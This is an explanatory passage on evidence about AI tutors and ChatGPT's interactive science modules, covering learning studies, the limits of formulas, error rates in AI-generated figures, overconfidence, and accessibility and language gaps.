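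A little advice on how to use an AI tutor may sometimes be enough to help students learn more. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) reports two experiments with an AI assistant for an econometrics course in Chile. Encouraging students to use the assistant didn't improve their midterm results, but guidance on how to use it improved their final exam results. This fits with the Tennessee messages, which suggest that many students don't know how to get much out of a tutor.

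AI tutors look better when compared with human tutors. *StudentBench* (2026) describes an experiment in which students preparing for the GRE, an American exam for graduate school applicants, had an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. Students with an AI tutor and those with a human tutor made equivalent gains. The students attended organized sessions, so getting them to talk to the tutor wasn't a problem.

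Google's LearnLM team and the math platform Eedi tested AI tutoring under human supervision with 165 students at five British schools. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), an AI wrote messages that an expert tutor checked before students saw them. Students who received these messages did at least as well as those whose tutors wrote everything themselves. This is promising for schools that can't afford many tutors, but a student using ChatGPT alone has nobody to check its messages.

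Matching a human tutor would be a considerable achievement for an AI. Oreopoulos and Low cite research in which human tutoring raised scores by about 0.3 standard deviations on average. Intensive tutoring programs often cost several thousand dollars per student each year, while Khan Academy with Khanmigo cost about $15, so even a small benefit can be worthwhile.

### Should an AI tutor withhold answers?

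The Turkish experiment strongly supports withholding answers, at least while students practice. A student who gets the full solution to a lens problem has little reason to work out why the image jumps.

But withholding answers doesn't guarantee that students learn. Khanmigo withheld them, and many students avoided using it. The tutor version in Turkey prevented a loss but didn't produce a gain. A student who is stuck may learn more from a clear worked solution than from another question about what to try next.

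Delaying access to an AI tutor can also reduce learning. In *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study an economics textbook before a test without AI. One group had no AI tutor, one could use a tutor throughout and one could use it only after the first 10 minutes. The researchers found that access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations on average, and that students who had it throughout scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to wait.

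The economics students and the Turkish students had different tasks, which may be why the results seem to conflict. The Turkish students had problems to solve, and an answer from the chatbot could replace the work. The economics students had a text to understand and no homework to hand in, so asking for an explanation was a way of studying it. The same chatbot may therefore help students who ask why a formula works and harm those who ask it to do their homework.

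Which problem the student sees next may also matter. In a study of close to 800 Taiwanese high school students learning to program in Python, everyone had the same AI tutor, according to The Hechinger Report. For some students, software adapted the order of the problems to them. These students scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam, Hamsa Bastani, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton. Since both groups could ask the chatbot for help, the gain must have come from the choice of practice problems.

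### Does the benefit last?

The Harvard result comes from a test right after the lesson, so it can't show what students remembered later.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 6,000 middle school students in Hamilton County, the same district as the Khanmigo trial. Help from an AI tutor made students more likely to get the next question right, but the benefit was small and uncertain on a short test a week later.

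The most encouraging later results came from students who used the AI tutor during mastery practice, which required three correct answers in a row. Mastery practice without the tutor didn't improve later scores. The gains from combining the two were mostly on the type of exercise students had practiced, and the evidence for them was weak. The researchers conclude that the value of an AI tutor depends on getting students to work through their mistakes.

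The Tennessee trial covered two school years but doesn't show how long the gains last, because the first-year effect was only 0.02, too small for the researchers to tell whether any of it survived the summer. The Sierra Leone result comes from a test at the end of the nine-week lesson period. Google's researchers say longer studies are still needed.

OpenAI is working with the University of Tartu and Stanford to study nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 over several months. The researchers plan to look at test scores, how well students remember earlier material, and whether they keep trying when a problem is hard. If ChatGPT makes homework easier but leaves students less willing to struggle with a problem, a study like this is much more likely to detect it than an exam after a 40-minute session.

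## Where can the explanation or the picture mislead?

A module can work perfectly and still give a student a wrong idea. The formula behind it may not fit the situation, the AI may have made a mistake in the text or figure, or the student may misread a correct figure.

### When the formula stops working

Many of the science formulas on OpenAI's list are accurate only under certain conditions. Sliders make this easy to forget, because they can move just as smoothly through values for which the formula is inaccurate.

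In a simple module for Ohm's law, changing the voltage doesn't change the resistance the student has set. A lamp's resistance rises with the voltage, because the larger current heats the filament and hot tungsten has a much higher resistance than cold tungsten. A lamp that draws 3 amperes when fully lit at 12 volts has a resistance of 4 ohms. If the student halves the voltage and leaves the resistance at 4 ohms, the module will show 1.5 amperes. The real lamp would draw about 2 amperes, because its cooler filament has a resistance of only about 3 ohms.

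The error is largest when someone switches the lamp on. A cold filament may have a tenth of its working resistance. At 0.4 ohms, 12 volts could briefly drive 30 amperes through it. The error comes from assuming that the resistance stays the same, and the formula still gives the right current if the student enters the filament's resistance at that moment.

A module could warn students by putting "at constant temperature" beside the resistance slider. Letting them switch between a resistor and a lamp would be even better. A graph of current against voltage is a straight line for the resistor and a curve that gradually flattens for the lamp.

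Hooke's law stops holding when a spring is stretched too far. The formula is F = kx, where F is the force, x is how far the spring has stretched and k is its stiffness. If k is 100 newtons per meter, stretching the spring 10 cm takes 10 newtons and stretching it 20 cm takes 20. Suppose this spring reaches its elastic limit, the point where it starts to deform permanently, at 25 cm. A slider could continue to 50 cm and show 50 newtons, but the real spring would no longer follow the formula.

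The slider is especially misleading here because dragging it back to zero returns the spring to its original length, while a real overstretched spring stays longer. To show this, a module would have to mark the elastic limit on the graph and, once the student had passed it, draw a different line as they dragged the slider back.

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, treats molecules as points that take up no space and don't attract each other. This works well when the molecules are far apart. The table shows how accurate the formula is for one mole of carbon dioxide, about 44 grams, at 27°C. One bar is roughly normal air pressure.

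| Volume | Pressure from the formula | Approximate real pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 25 liters | 1 bar | 1 bar |
| 0.5 liters | 50 bar | 39 bar |
| 0.1 liters | 249 bar | 67 bar |

At half a liter, the attraction between the molecules lowers the pressure. At a tenth of a liter, some of the carbon dioxide has turned into liquid, which the formula doesn't account for. A module could shade the part of the graph where the error exceeds, say, 5%. For carbon dioxide at this temperature, that part begins at around 10 bar. The student would need to specify the gas, because the limit is different for each one.

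OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement where the formulas stop being accurate, although individual modules may show this. The designers of a prepared module could mark the limits. They could also stop a spring module's slider before the elastic limit, but then students wouldn't learn from the module that the limit exists. With any module, students can ask ChatGPT when the formula stops being accurate, and it will probably answer well because these limits are standard textbook material.

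### Figures that work but are wrong

AI models can also make mistakes when they build a figure. None of the studies below tested OpenAI's March modules or Intelligent UI, so they are better evidence of what mistakes can happen than of how often ChatGPT makes them.

In *InteractScience* (2025), Chen, Liu and colleagues gave models detailed plans for science demonstrations with sliders and buttons. In *Beyond Static Charts* (2026), Rahman, Kartha and Prince asked for interactive charts of real data. In *Harnessing Generative UI for Education* (Kovshov, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), Google's researchers had Gemini build school simulations with five levels of difficulty. The other two tasks were much more specialized. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covered simulations for engineers, and *MathVis* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covered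 still figures for advanced mathematics.

| Task | Model | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science demonstrations | GPT-5 | Passed 39% of tests of the controls | Chen and colleagues |
| Interactive charts | Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.5% met the required standard | Rahman and colleagues |
| School simulations | Gemini | 3.5% passed every check at first, 69.3% after ten rounds of correction | Kovshov and colleagues |
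| Engineering simulations | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41–60% of those that ran solved the wrong problem | Song and colleagues |
| Engineering simulations | GPT-6 Sol | 68% of those that ran solved the wrong problem | Song and colleagues |
| Advanced math figures | GPT-6 Astra | 31% were right on the first attempt | Wei and colleagues |

The older rates don't describe current models, because OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5 came out in 2025. The tests were also strict, so a science demonstration could fail because a button didn't follow the plan, even if nothing in it was scientifically false.

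More worryingly, faulty figures can look normal. In the tests of science demonstrations, software simulating a user could operate GPT-5's controls about 90% of the time. But when Chen and colleagues inspected 90 demonstrations from three models, they found logical or scientific errors in 53% of them. One demonstration of a weight on a spring closely resembled the correct picture, but the spring was wrong.

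Intelligent UI uses GPT-6 Sol on most paid plans. Most of that model's engineering simulations that ran had at least one wrong equation, starting condition or other part of the problem. In a subset that Song and colleagues checked, 56 of 63 faulty simulations differed from the correct solution by more than 1%. The generated wing that never stalls has the same kind of fault.

Even so, 68% would be a very poor estimate for a school topic. The simulations involved specialist software and several interacting physical processes, and Song and colleagues ran OpenAI's models with reasoning turned off. The share also covers only simulations that ran, so a model that gets more difficult ones to run could look worse.

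GPT-6 Astra's 31% also comes from an unusually hard test, which covered topics such as complex analysis and allowed no drawing tools. About 94% of its figures passed the technical checks, so most of the failures were in the mathematics or the presentation. All three attempts were right on only 24% of the tasks, so asking again wasn't a dependable solution.

A model that can solve a problem may still draw it badly. *Solving Is Not Drawing* (Peng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models, mostly smaller ones, could write code for diagrams of olympiad geometry problems. Models like these do very well on competition math, but only 36% of the programs in this test produced a diagram at all. The best average score for matching the correct diagram was 53 out of 100. Giving the models the full solution hardly helped, which suggests the difficulty was in the drawing.

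*Math-Vision Diagrams* (2026), by Kashyap, Byadarhaly and colleagues, describes a similar problem with GPT-5.4, which often wrote overly complicated code that produced a picture but used the wrong coordinates. The researchers warn that a single misplaced label can make a diagram misleading. For example, if the label c in a 3-4-5 triangle were on the side of length 4, a student using the Pythagorean theorem would calculate that side's length as √(3² + 5²), or about 5.83.

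Checking and correcting helps a lot, as the Gemini simulations show. The first versions often failed for reasons unrelated to science, such as a table that ran off the screen. Fixing one fault sometimes caused another, so the system needed several rounds. Teachers of the subjects then reviewed simulations on 40 topics that had passed every automatic check. They accepted 86% and rejected the rest, so the automatic checks can't replace a teacher's. Kovshov and colleagues designed their system so that teachers choose from several versions.

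Teachers can also make the checking part of the lesson. *Transforming Science Learning Materials in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* recommends critiquing AI-made simulations, among other activities. For example, a class that has just measured the current through a real lamp could look for errors in an AI-generated circuit.

### Mistakes in the written explanation

ChatGPT's written physics is probably more reliable than its figures, at least for problems with a definite answer. Some low published scores are misleading because the tests were faulty. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists check six popular tests. After they removed flawed questions and corrected the grading, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 83% to 92% on an undergraduate physics test and from 13% to 95% on another test.

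For the three tests drawn from public sources, the physicists examined 152 questions that the model had apparently got wrong every time. Only four were the model's mistakes. The others came from bad questions, wrong reference answers or graders that failed to recognize a correct answer in a different form. The model may have seen some of these questions in training, so its scores could be slightly too high. It also did well on harder, original questions.

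Smaller models make more mistakes. In *AI Meets Mathematics Education* (2026), a lightweight assistant for a large university math course gave fully correct answers to 75.3% of questions and mostly correct answers to another 12%. These results are useful to a university choosing a cheap model, but they aren't a good estimate of ChatGPT's accuracy.

Explaining a formula is also easier than working out what a student has misunderstood. In *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026), ChatGPT 5.5 Instant scored 98% for recognizing that a student had made a mistake, 75.5% for locating the mistake, and 59.5% for giving a useful next step. Another AI did the grading, so the exact figures may be off, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a student who asks "Why did I get this wrong?" should be more cautious about the answer than one who asks what the lens equation means.

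Prepared material can help prevent errors. In the British trial by Google and Eedi, the AI tutor received the problem, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception. Human tutors found five factual errors in its 3,617 messages, about 0.1%, according to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. They looked for errors among the messages they had edited or rewritten, so they could have missed mistakes in those they had approved. Even if the true number were several times higher, the error rate would still be very low.

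A student can catch some errors by comparing the explanation with the figure. If the text gives the hypotenuse as 7.21 and the figure shows 7.5, at least one of them is wrong. If the two match, both could still be wrong, because the same AI may have used the same wrong formula for both.

### Feeling sure too soon

Students can also misread an accurate graph. For example, $1,000 grows to $2,653 in 20 years at 5% compound interest, and to $6,727 at 10%. If the graph's vertical axis rescales to fit each result, both curves start near the bottom left and finish near the top right. A student who looks only at the curve could conclude that the rate makes little difference.

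Doubling both shorter sides of a right triangle can also appear to change nothing if the module shrinks the picture to fit the screen. A fixed scale would prevent this, and so would leaving a faint copy of the previous figure behind the new one. OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement whether its modules do either.

Wei and colleagues found that AI-made figures could contain all the necessary elements and still confuse people. Students may not notice that they are confused, especially when the controls are easy to use and every movement produces a sensible-looking result.

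There is good evidence that clear explanations can make people feel more prepared without clearly improving their scores. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), Asher, Cao and Carvalho taught 400 American adults to write equations for fencing problems. Everyone first tried each problem without help. One group then saw only the correct equation. A second also got an explanation with a labeled diagram, and a third got all of that plus an AI's explanation of any mistake they had made. In the fourth, an AI tutor asked questions to help people correct their own mistakes.

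The three groups that got explanations or tutoring felt better prepared for the test than the first group, by 0.33 standard deviations on average, but they didn't score reliably higher. The second group is the most relevant to ChatGPT's modules because it had text and a correct diagram. For these beginners, the extra material may have added little beyond what they learned from seeing the right equation.

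The tutored group accounts for some of that extra confidence, and it did learn more. It scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the two groups that only got explanations, but just on questions similar to the practice problems. It felt better prepared by 0.52 standard deviations. Confidence and test scores are different measures, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that even useful tutoring can make people overconfident.

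This experiment didn't test sliders, so it is only indirect evidence about interactive modules. A slider could increase overconfidence if students only watch the result, or reduce it if they predict the result first.

One conversation from the experiment shows why it helps to commit to an answer. A participant had to write an equation for a rectangular yard with 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate in one side. They left out the entire side with the gate. The tutor asked whether the gate took up the whole side or just 10 feet of it, and the participant corrected the equation to 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. If they had only looked at a diagram of the yard, the mistake might have gone unnoticed.

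Students could get a similar benefit from a module by predicting each result before they see it, then trying a new problem without the figure. This takes longer, but it needn't put them off. In the fencing experiment, Asher and colleagues found that tutoring took about 13 minutes, versus about 7 for the other groups, but tutored people found the session more interesting and less frustrating than those who only got explanations. The tutor helped them correct 64% of their mistakes, and people who corrected more tended to do better on the test.

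### Who may be left out?

A figure that responds to dragging may be of little use to someone who can't see it or can't use a mouse or touchscreen. OpenAI doesn't mention screen readers, keyboard controls or supported languages in its March announcement or in its release notes for the launch of Intelligent UI. The features may still work well for many of these users, and OpenAI may cover accessibility elsewhere, but a school can't tell from these two sources.

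Blind people often use a screen reader, a program that reads text and the names of controls aloud. When the user moves a slider in a triangle module, the screen reader would need to announce something like "side a, 6" and then the new hypotenuse, 7.21. An ordinary image description would be out of date once the figure changed. If it still gave the hypotenuse as 5, a blind student would get the wrong answer even though the module had calculated the right one.

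A table of values may be even better. A student could read that the hypotenuse is 5, 5.66, 6.40 and 7.21 as side a increases from 3 to 6, and notice that the length grows by slightly more each time. ChatGPT can write this table in the conversation whether or not the module is accessible. The student should ask for the formula too, because a table with only a few values might not show a sudden change like the one in the lens equation.

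People with low vision may miss important parts of the figure and may need larger labels, thicker lines and stronger contrast. Many color-blind students would also struggle with a graph that uses only color to distinguish the lamp from the resistor. Labeling each line directly would help both groups and make the graph easier for everyone else to read.

Someone who uses only a keyboard can usually move a standard slider with the arrow keys. A point on a grid, like those TechRadar's reviewer dragged, is harder to move unless the developer has added keyboard controls. A box for typing the coordinates would solve this. It would also help someone with a hand tremor, or anyone who wants an exact value, such as 7 rather than 6.9.

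Intelligent UI could make some of this easier, because if OpenAI gives its ready-made slider good keyboard controls, every interface with that slider can have them. But the AI still has to write the labels and descriptions for each new figure. A blind student can't check a description against the picture, so the numbers and the formula need to be available as text.

The modules may also work less well in some languages, even though OpenAI released them worldwide. OpenAI has given more specific language information about other features. In October, for example, it announced new ChatGPT voices for French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Mexican Spanish. It also warned that the quality of ChatGPT's audio transcripts may vary across languages.

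Translating the words in a module may not be enough, even for a major language. German textbooks usually write voltage as U, not V, and use a comma where American ones use a decimal point. A German student could read "1.629" as one thousand six hundred and twenty-nine. Arabic and Hebrew are written right to left, so labels and controls may need a different layout.

The problems are likely to be worse in languages with little written material for AI models to learn from. An explanation could sound fluent but use the wrong word for a scientific term, and a beginner could not easily notice. A student who also reads English could compare it with an English version. For other students, the best safeguard is probably a teacher who knows the subject in their language and can check the terms, symbols and numbers before the class uses the explanation.
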